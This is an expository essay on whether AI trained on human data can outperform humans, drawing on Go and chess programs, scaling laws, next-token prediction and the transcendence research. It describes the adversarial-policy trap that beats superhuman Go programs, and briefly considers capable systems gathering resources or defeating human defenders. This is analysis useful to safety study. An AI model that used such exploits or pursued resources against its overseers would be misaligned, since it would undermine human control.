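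*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach people chess concepts that only a machine had learned. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its neural network for concepts, which they defined as directions in the network's internal activity that distinguish one kind of position from another. They kept a concept only if it helped a weaker version of the network choose better moves and appeared to be new compared with a record of human games.

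Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to a second set, and attempted a third set they had not seen. All four scored higher on the third set than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each set had only about a dozen puzzles, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so ordinary practice could account for some of the gain. The researchers had also chosen the concepts because they were teachable. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of the concepts a superhuman program uses, but it gives no estimate of how many they could never learn.

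Neither study suggests that people are catching up with the programs. A professional who learns from a program still has to work out the moves alone at the board. After professionals had trained this way for ten years, Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone handicap against a program.

### How amateurs beat a superhuman program

According to 羊城晚报, people playing a Go program treat its odd moves much as Arbital's observer treats Deep Blue's. If the program starts a fight, or ignores a group of its own stones that looks weak, its opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. Human players therefore usually avoid fighting, as Shin Jin-seo did when he played to keep his early lead.

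When a superhuman Go program ignores a group that looks weak, inferring that the group is safe can be badly wrong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it didn't play Go well in any ordinary sense. Its main trick was to let KataGo surround a small group of stones and then surround the ring KataGo had formed. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

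People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs, so the flaw was not unique to KataGo.

Attempts to remove the weakness have had limited success. KataGo's developers added examples of the trap to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others: repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers, and giving it a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trap.

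These results are consistent with KataGo being superhuman, since it beats professionals in the positions that arise in normal play, and those positions determine its rating. But predicting that the stronger player will win means assuming that the opponent isn't looking for positions where that player is weak. Regan made the same point about chess in his 2025 notes. An opponent who knew a program's fixed strategy in advance could steer the game towards its errors, so his estimate of the ceiling assumes some randomness in play. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to defend against a superhuman system, but Wang and colleagues could test their attacker against KataGo as often as they liked, while someone defending against a real system may get only one attempt.

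### Outside the board

Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would try to win because they had written down what winning meant. For many AI systems, nobody has written down an equivalent goal. Training shapes their behavior, and their developers have to infer what goal they have, if any. Someone who doesn't know a system's goal can predict only that the system will probably achieve it, which is much less useful than predicting that a chess program will win.

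Arbital argues that an observer could still make some predictions about a more capable system. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, people might expect a capable system to gather energy or other resources for almost any goal. This reasoning is plausible for a system that pursues some goal consistently, but a system can be very capable at individual tasks without pursuing any goal consistently.

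Games also give programs a perfect simulator. The rules determine exactly what position follows each move, so a program can check a plan by playing it out, and can practise on millions of games using only computation. Outside games, plans depend on an imperfect model of the world, and small errors in that model can grow, as they do in weather forecasts.

Results also depend on where each side starts. Both sides in chess start with the same pieces, so a rating gap translates directly into expected results. Shin Jin-seo's wins show that a moderate head start can outweigh superior skill, even in a game decided almost entirely by skill. A very intelligent system that began with little money, hardware or human help might lose to people who had plenty of all three, and we could not work out how large an advantage people would need from an Elo gap measured on equal terms.

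The rules of a game also limit what a stronger player can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock over the board. People defending a computer network can't rely on such limits. An attacker could exploit a flaw that nobody has described, or ignore the software and persuade an employee to hand over a password.

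## What the task of predicting human text demands

AlphaGo Zero could learn from games against itself, but a language model in pretraining learns to predict text that people wrote. This doesn't mean that the model can't become more capable than those people, as Yudkowsky explained in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models. According to one participant in an online discussion, skilled Google engineers have argued in conversation that even a huge neural network has to stop at human level, because the internet is at human level.

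### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take far more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The person who made the list only had to multiply 89 by 97. A model reading from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but finding them from their product is impractical, and Yudkowsky did not expect any GPT to do it.

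Much ordinary text has the same structure, because authors know things they haven't yet told the reader. Scientists run an experiment and then write down the result, but a model that has read only the description of the method has to predict the result. Journalists report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. An author may spend days on a paragraph, while the model has a fixed number of computing steps for each token. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make, because people make them without trying, but the model has to predict which mistake a particular person will make.

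In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, imagine an AI that has read only texts written up to 1601 and has to predict each entry in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's journal. In the late 1500s, Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night but never discovered the laws behind its motion. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards through the sky, and training would strengthen whatever parts of the AI helped it predict when. Brahe could observe Mars before writing each entry, but the AI would have to predict its position, so it would do best if it understood the planets better than he did. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that this is possible in principle, and in 2025 they thought language models were "not quite there yet".

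### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Even a perfect theory of the planets would not predict Brahe's entries exactly, because his measurements contained small errors. Ordinary text is also partly unpredictable. When a writer could equally well choose "big" or "large", nothing in the earlier text indicates which word will come next.

A formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separates this unpredictable part from the rest of the loss. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes at DeepMind and fitted their losses with

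L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the average loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other five numbers are constants that they chose to match the measurements.

A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34, so ten times as many weights would cut this term by slightly more than half. B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training. They estimated b at 0.28, so ten times as much text would cut this term by slightly less than half. As N and D grow without limit, both terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E.

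E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which gives each possible next token the right probability given the text so far. Hoffmann and colleagues call it the "entropy of natural text" (entropy measures unpredictability) and estimate it at 1.69. Since loss is −ln p, even an ideal predictor would typically give the true next token a probability of only e^(−1.69), or about 18%.

The value of E depends on how researchers fit the curve. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the same formula. They found that the original fit was poor, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. The table applies both fits to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

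| Part of Chinchilla's predicted loss | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E, which no model can remove | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Limited model size | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Limited training | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Loss that a better model could remove | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Refitting the curve makes the estimate of removable loss about a third smaller, though the model hasn't changed. Forecasts for larger models vary even more. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of real training runs and looked for curves that fit the data at least as well as the standard method's curve. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training run, the estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The formula may also be too simple, because it treats the effects of model size and data as separate. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*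 (2026) reports evidence that they interact.

A fitted E may also include loss that a far more capable system could remove. In Yudkowsky's list, the product determines the two primes, so a predictor with unlimited computation would have almost no loss on the primes. But none of the models used in the fit could factor very large numbers. Their loss on such lines would have stayed about the same at every size, so the fit would have included it in E.

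### How much ability a small fall in loss could hold

According to the two fits, even a perfect predictor would have a loss only 8% to 12% below Chinchilla's. A model could still go from almost always failing at hard problems to usually solving them with hardly any change in its loss, because loss is an average over all tokens and few of them require hard thinking. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a difficult problem, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045, which is 2% or 3% of the removable loss in the table.

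Small differences in loss have accompanied large differences in test scores. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with the same amount of computation. Chinchilla's loss on a collection of web pages was only about 3.5% lower than Gopher's, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was 67.5%, more than 7 points higher. The lower loss did not bring better reasoning in every subject. The score in college physics rose from 34% to 46%, while the score in college mathematics fell from 37% to 32%.

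A small error in matching Brahe's data led Johannes Kepler to give up circular orbits for ellipses. Kepler had built a model that gave the direction of Mars from the Sun to within 2.2 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), according to *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse*. This was about as precise as the observations. But the model gave the wrong distances, and when Kepler corrected them, the directions were off by up to 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. He trusted Brahe's measurements too much to ignore this error.

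The idea that the remaining loss on human text contains anything comparable is only a conjecture. The loss might consist mostly of obscure names, dates and habits of phrasing, which a model could learn without reasoning any better. The formula gives only totals, so it can't show whether this is so. The toy calculation above also implies that if hard reasoning accounts for a tiny part of the loss, training rewards it only slightly, and a model may improve at many easier things first.

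### People and models at the same task

The scaling formula doesn't show where people would fall on the loss scale. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tried to find out by having 60 people read passages from the web one token at a time and guess each next token. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million weights also beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

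Part of the gap arose because tokens are often fragments of words, which people aren't used to guessing. It narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. Models also learn to give every token a probability, which is slightly different from guessing the likeliest one. In a second experiment, 54 people judged which of two tokens was the real one and how confident they were. They scored worse than GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, though some found the scoring hard to understand, and people are often bad at stating probabilities.

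Even small language models were better than people at predicting human text years ago, but GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than a person. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Predicting web text also rewards knowing a huge number of facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that they could still be poor at planning. Their success at prediction was therefore only weak evidence that they would outperform people at anything else.

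### What the objective rewards and what training produces

Yudkowsky ended *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* with the stronger claim that the task GPTs learn is "harder than being an actual human". A critic who replied on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, agreed that learning to predict text need not stop at human level but objected that Yudkowsky had compared perfect performance at the model's task with ordinary human performance at the human one. The critic argued that human brains also try to predict what their senses will tell them, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting text perfectly. A physicist who analyses data from a particle collider, for example, needs a model of what enormous numbers of collisions will produce.

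The critic thought it more important that brains and models both have limited resources and must use them where they reduce prediction errors the most. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that could give a 20% chance to the next nonsense word a person was about to make up. Training puts little pressure on a real model to develop this ability, because it would take a vast amount of computation and improve very few predictions.

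Another example from the discussion is a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play is extremely hard because it requires breaking the encryption. A system trained on this game would probably never do that, and would instead play at random and win a third of its games. The difficulty of perfect play is therefore almost no evidence of how capable the system becomes.

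Yudkowsky later endorsed a more modest reading of his claim in the comments, that predicting text perfectly is harder than predicting it as well as a human does. The same is true of chess and of calculating digits of pi. This version is correct and answers the engineers' argument, but it only removes a supposed ceiling. We can't use it to estimate how close a real model will get to perfect prediction, or how capable the model will be at other tasks when it gets there.

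The training task also doesn't determine how a model makes its predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about either. The essay describes an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude's method would be hard to guess from the instruction to predict the next token. It tracks its position in the line using a spiral-shaped curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating such curves.

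Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay whether a model's most useful thinking is its own, developed to predict human text, or a prediction of how people would think. To forecast how a news story will end, for example, a model could predict the ending directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about it step by step. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano expected a model close to perfect prediction to have almost no use for such copying, but he also expected AI to transform society well before any model came that close. Copying people does not necessarily limit a model to their level, since experiments on transcendence have produced models that outperform everyone whose data they learned from.

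### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like the Brahe example. They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of planetary positions (20 billion tokens), each from a different simulated solar system. The model learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

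Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics by giving it a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the planet's and the sun's masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For our own solar system, the researchers trained the model a little further on the true force at 1% of the points, but it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also searched for the formula that best described the model's force predictions in five samples of simulated solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times, so the task was feasible.

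Models that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves had a similar weakness. Their top choice for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places while still getting the set of legal moves right. It had often learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

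The researchers also gave a small version of the force test to three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the true force at 10 of 450 points in a solar system and had to predict the rest, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. Far stronger models have since replaced all three, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

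The main experiment is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument than it first appears, because learning Newton's law would have done little to help the model predict its training data. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation for each planet, leaving out the planets' pull on one another. Every orbit was therefore a perfect ellipse, and Kepler's laws were enough to predict it. Brahe's journal would have had much the same limitation, since Kepler's ellipses matched it about as well as Brahe's measurement errors allowed. Learning Kepler's laws, which Brahe never found, would have helped an AI predict the journal, but going on to learn Newton's law would have helped little more.

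In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the model's design also mattered. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and their model began training with no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, its map of space was only rough. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. Given 100 past positions, their model learned to fit ellipses, and the researchers could read the size and shape of the orbit from its internal activity almost perfectly. Given only the last two positions, it learned a representation from which they could read the gravitational force just as well, with an R² of about 0.999.

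The results show that this kind of model can represent Newtonian forces, but the researchers had to guide it to do so. They limited it to two positions because they already knew that two recent positions determine the next one in Newtonian mechanics. They also had to know which quantities to look for inside the model. They did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of whether a model could apply what it had learned to a new task.

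The model that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately than the one that computed forces, because it was less sensitive to noise. Training that rewarded only accurate prediction would therefore have favoured Kepler's approach over Newton's. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian model would do better in situations unlike its training data. For example, if a spacecraft fired its engine, a model that computes forces could in principle add the thrust, while one that only continues ellipses could not. But the training data included no engine firings, so the ability to account for them would not have lowered the loss.

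## How a model can outperform the people it learned from

A model that only imitates people can outperform every one of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Transcendence* and worked out some of the conditions for it. They considered imitation alone, without reinforcement learning or a verifier, so any gain over the sources must come from how the model combines them.

### Why copying the average isn't enough

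Suppose that k experts answer questions. Given a question x, expert i gives the answer y with probability f_i(y|x), and a reward r(x, y) scores the answer. R(f_i) is that expert's average reward over a set of test questions. An expert picked at random supplies each answer in the training data, so the data follow the average of all the experts:

f(y|x) = [f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]/k

An ideal model with unlimited data gets the lowest possible loss by learning exactly this average. Transcendence occurs when the model's reward is higher than the best expert's:

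R(model) > max R(f_i)

Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1 is that a model can't outperform the best of its experts by sampling answers from the average of their distributions. Such a model does as well as someone who picks an expert at random for each question and gives that expert's answer. Its reward is therefore the mean of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's. If three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model scores 60%. The engineers who expected models to stop at human level slightly overestimated this kind of imitation, because it only matches the average of its sources.

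### Temperature and the majority vote

A setting called temperature, written τ, can adjust the probabilities a model learned so that it favours its most likely answers more or less strongly. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. If a model gives one chess move a probability of 40% and three others 20% each, then at τ = 0.5 the program squares these numbers and rescales them, which raises the first move's probability to 57%. At τ = 0.1 that probability is 99.7%, and it approaches 100% as τ approaches zero.

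Under Proposition 2, a model beats its best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing its most probable answer would beat that expert. Choosing that answer works like a vote among the experts, so whether it helps depends on how their errors are distributed.

Suppose three chess players each find the best move 40% of the time and spread their errors over many other moves. A model that learns the average of their choices gives the best move a probability of 40% and every other move much less. At τ = 1 the model plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do, but near τ = 0 it plays that move almost every time.

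Suppose two of the players make the same tempting blunder the other 60% of the time, and the third makes it 10% of the time. The blunder's average is (60 + 60 + 10)/3, or about 43%, which is more than the best move's 40%. A model at low temperature then blunders every time and is worse than all three players.

Bad habits do less harm when they differ from player to player. If each of three players makes a different blunder 60% of the time, each blunder averages only 20%, and the best move wins the vote again even though it is nobody's most frequent choice. A model can also outperform a single person it learned from. If that person knows the right answers but makes random slips, the model can learn the answers without the slips.

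### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with games from Lichess, a chess website. They trained models with 50 million weights to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. They gave the models no board, no rules and no reward for good moves. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish.

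The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 0.95 points a game against one rated 1000. The models outperformed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

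The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move by the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how amateurs often play chess, reasonably for most of a game and then losing it with one blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so a vote among them removes many blunders.

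Zhang and colleagues think the strongest group's games were not diverse enough for the vote to help. They compared positions that had come up more than 100 times and found that the choice of moves varied less in the data with higher rating limits. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is much like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If so, players rated 1500 mostly share the same gaps in knowledge, and a vote among them can't fill those gaps. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three sets of games. The model is also small and plays without seeing the board, so it might have reached its own limit at around 1500.

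Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, though that test didn't compare the models with the people whose text they learned from. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

### When the experts share a mistake

Professionals can share mistakes as thoroughly as the two chess players in the example. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes an extreme case involving A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which works better. Fifteen experts tried to predict the winners. They agreed strongly with one another, but their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases, no better than tossing a coin.

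A standard formula converts that agreement into a number of independent opinions:

effective experts = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of experts and ρ measures how closely their answers agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (complete agreement). With n = 15 and ρ = 0.54, the result is 15/8.56, or about 1.8, so the fifteen experts were worth fewer than two independent ones. Sixteen votes from language models were likewise worth about two independent votes. A model that learned from these experts' writing and answered at a low temperature would probably just repeat their shared beliefs more consistently.

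### Learning from the right specialist

Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In practice, lawyers write more about law than about cryptography, and this can let a model outperform its sources without a change in temperature.

For example, suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test divided equally between the fields, each scores 50%. If each wrote 90% of the training text in their own field and 10% in the other's, a model sampling at temperature τ = 1 would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If each had written half of the text in each field, the model would score 50%.

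Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this route "skill selection". They prove that with two experts, a model can beat both this way only if the expert who writes more on a question also tends to be better at answering it. They call the removal of scattered errors "skill denoising", and they use "skill generalisation" for combining what different sources know to answer questions that none of them could answer.

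To study each route separately, Abreu and colleagues built an artificial set of facts. They took the structure of a real database, in which each fact links two things (such as a person and a country), and replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could already know the answers. They then simulated experts, each with a different set of beliefs, and trained language models on paragraphs generated from those beliefs.

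In the denoising experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. On a typical question, about 20 experts had the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. At temperature τ = 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20%, as Proposition 1 implies.

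To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 fields and gave each expert strong knowledge of some of them. Even when each expert knew only 1% of all the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other fields. On the internet, people probably stick to what they know more in cryptography, where few outsiders write at length, than in nutrition, where nearly everyone has an opinion.

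### Combining facts that no one source holds

Generalisation was much harder. Suppose one person knows who wrote a song, and another knows where that songwriter was born. Neither can say where the song's writer was born, but someone who knew both facts could. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. They then tested it on two-step questions that required facts from two experts' fields.

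The model knew nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of the crossing questions. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, scored 20%. Rewording the training facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37%.

The score rose to more than 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering. Writing down the songwriter's name splits the hard problem into two easy ones, because some expert could have answered the question that remains. The experiment used a model with only a billion weights, and current models routinely write out their steps. The low score is therefore better evidence of how well a model can connect facts without writing anything down than of what current systems can do.

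### More than anyone can read

The real written record contains the work of far more specialists than any person could read. Someone who read 300 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 60 years would get through about 3 billion words. Chinchilla, the 2022 DeepMind model described earlier, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is more than 300 times as much. Many later models have trained on more.

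Even one field can have too much literature for a person to read. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, trained a model further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience articles from 2002 to 2022. At the same pace, a person would need almost 19 years to read them, and thousands of new articles would appear in the meantime.

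These figures overstate the model's advantage, because much of the internet is repetitive or wrong, and people learn from many things besides reading. But they help explain how a model could know more fields than any person does. There may also be important conclusions that follow from combining papers that no single person has read together.

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found one such conclusion in 1986. He proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold makes blood vessels in the fingers close up. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compares 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. The two groups almost never cited each other, and nobody had published the conclusion that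 follows from combining them.

The idea did fairly well in a small clinical trial. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes 32 patients who took either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. The benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), a letter about an earlier report of the trial, Swanson took the result as support for his broader claim that unconnected bodies of research can contain new knowledge.

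Swanson called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he found several others, including a link between magnesium and migraine. His method resembled the two-step questions about songwriters. He looked for one literature in which A affects B and a separate one in which B affects C, then asked whether A might affect C.

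A great many subjects share some B, which makes it hard to pick out the useful connections. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a later attempt to use a computer to rank everything that might be connected to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program counted shared links, and 1,512th with a more elaborate measure. On either list, a researcher would have had to consider more than a thousand other candidates before reaching fish oil. A system that has read everything still needs a way to tell which combinations are worth investigating.

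### Predicting the results of experiments

Luo and colleagues tested whether language models could use the scientific record to predict new findings. Their test, BrainBench, has 200 cases based on recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each case pairs a real abstract with a copy in which a neuroscientist has changed the result, and the task is to pick the real one. A model's pick was the version it gave the higher probability (in effect, the lower loss).

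The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Counting only the answers from people with the most expertise on each question raised the human score to 66.2%. Every model compared with the neuroscientists outscored them, including some with only 7 billion weights.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online in some form before the models were trained. They did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they must have been using the background and methods as well, not just picking out altered sentences that sounded odd.

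Models and people also found different questions difficult. The difficulty of questions for a typical model had a correlation of only 0.15 with their difficulty for the neuroscientists, compared with 0.75 between two models. The models evidently used information that people didn't, but the experiment doesn't show what it was. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. That makes it less likely that the models reasoned through each experiment as a neuroscientist would, and more likely that they had learned statistical patterns linking methods to results.

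The human scores are also for individuals. If the neuroscientists tended to make different errors, a vote among them would have scored higher, for the same reason that a low temperature helped the chess models.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared human experts with a language model trained to predict which of two research ideas would work better. Groups of five specialists in language processing pooled their judgments and spent more than 45 minutes on each prediction, but they were right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, about the same as guessing. The model did better.

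Models have done less well on later tests that require more than a choice between two options. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected 405 questions from physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025. Some were multiple choice, and others asked for a number or a description of the result. Human experts got about 20% right, and the models got between 14% and 26%.

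The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered least predictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they judged the result to be. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when they were more confident. One likely reason for the difference is that Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the models' probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate it themselves. A model may have useful information about its own uncertainty that it doesn't report accurately when asked.

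More recent models still have difficulty predicting laboratory results. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents up to eight hours to rank sets of experiments by outcome, for example ranking 13 chemical additives by the yield they would produce. The agents could search the web and run simulations, but not look up the results. A perfect ranking scored 1 and a random one averaged 0. The best agent on the public tasks scored 0.478. Running GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort instead of medium took almost five times as long without improving its score.

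The agents also tended to make the same mistakes. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measured results. Tu and colleagues found that agents relied heavily on simple rules of the form "more of this gives more of that", and often calculated quantities that were easy to simulate but didn't determine the outcome. A vote among agents that make the same assumptions would remove few of these errors.

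These results don't show whether the agents are ahead of scientists or behind them, because there is no human score for comparison. Tu and colleagues also left out experiments with an obvious trend and chose many tasks partly by how difficult GPT-6 Astra found them, so the agents might do better on a more typical set. The evidence for superhuman prediction is therefore strongest where a model has to recognise the more plausible of two options, and weaker where it has to work out the result itself, which is closer to what a scientist planning an experiment needs.

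### Why models that knew so much connected so little

If the record contains many undiscovered connections and models have read most of it, one might expect models to make discoveries constantly. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, asked why they had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and that this suggests a cure.

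Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) quotes Dwarkesh Patel's question in full. In 2023, the blog's writer had joked that models probably had made such connections but "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 he was less sure, and Patel reported that nobody had given him a good answer.

Swanson's experience gives the joke some support, because a connection is useful only if someone brings the right two subjects together. Most people ask a model about one subject at a time, and someone who already knows which two to ask about has done much of the work of finding the connection.

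In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern, a writer on AI, suggests that models lack two things that human researchers have. A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so it can't build on its own ideas from one day to the next. Gwern compares this to a form of amnesia that prevents people from forming new memories, and he knows of no one with that condition who produced a major new idea. A model also does nothing between requests, while people keep thinking in the background and sometimes have an idea about something they weren't working on.

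Gwern proposes a program that would repeatedly pick two concepts at random and ask a model to look for a connection. Another model would judge the result and store anything interesting, so that later rounds could build on it. The main problem is cost, because a million concepts form about 500 billion pairs and nearly all of them are useless. He roughly estimates that this background search would make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, and few users would pay that much for an occasional insight.

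The experiment with two-step questions suggests a more basic reason. A model can know both halves of an argument and still fail to join them unless it writes out the step between them. When a connection is unsuspected, the model has no cue for which step to write. This would explain why models that appeared to know so much needed such specific hints, though the experiment was too small and artificial to confirm it.

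Patel may also have expected too much of people. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before anyone proposed natural selection, and many people must have looked at accurate maps of the Atlantic without wondering whether the continents had once been joined. No one has memorised as much as a language model, so we don't know how many discoveries a person with that much in memory would make.

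By late 2026, AI systems had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, so the question's original premise no longer held. Those systems used training and search methods that went well beyond imitating text, and people had usually given them a specific problem to solve, so their success doesn't show that a model will notice important connections without being asked.

### How far pooling can go

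In the experiment with 5,000 fields, the gap in accuracy between the model and any individual expert reached almost 99 percentage points. But together the experts knew nearly all the facts, so an organisation that sent each question to the right expert would have been as accurate as the model, though slower and more expensive.

Denoising and selection therefore have a ceiling, though both may take a model far beyond any one person. Once a model always gives the answer its sources jointly favour, lowering the temperature further changes nothing. Selection can do no better on a topic than the best specialist who wrote about it.

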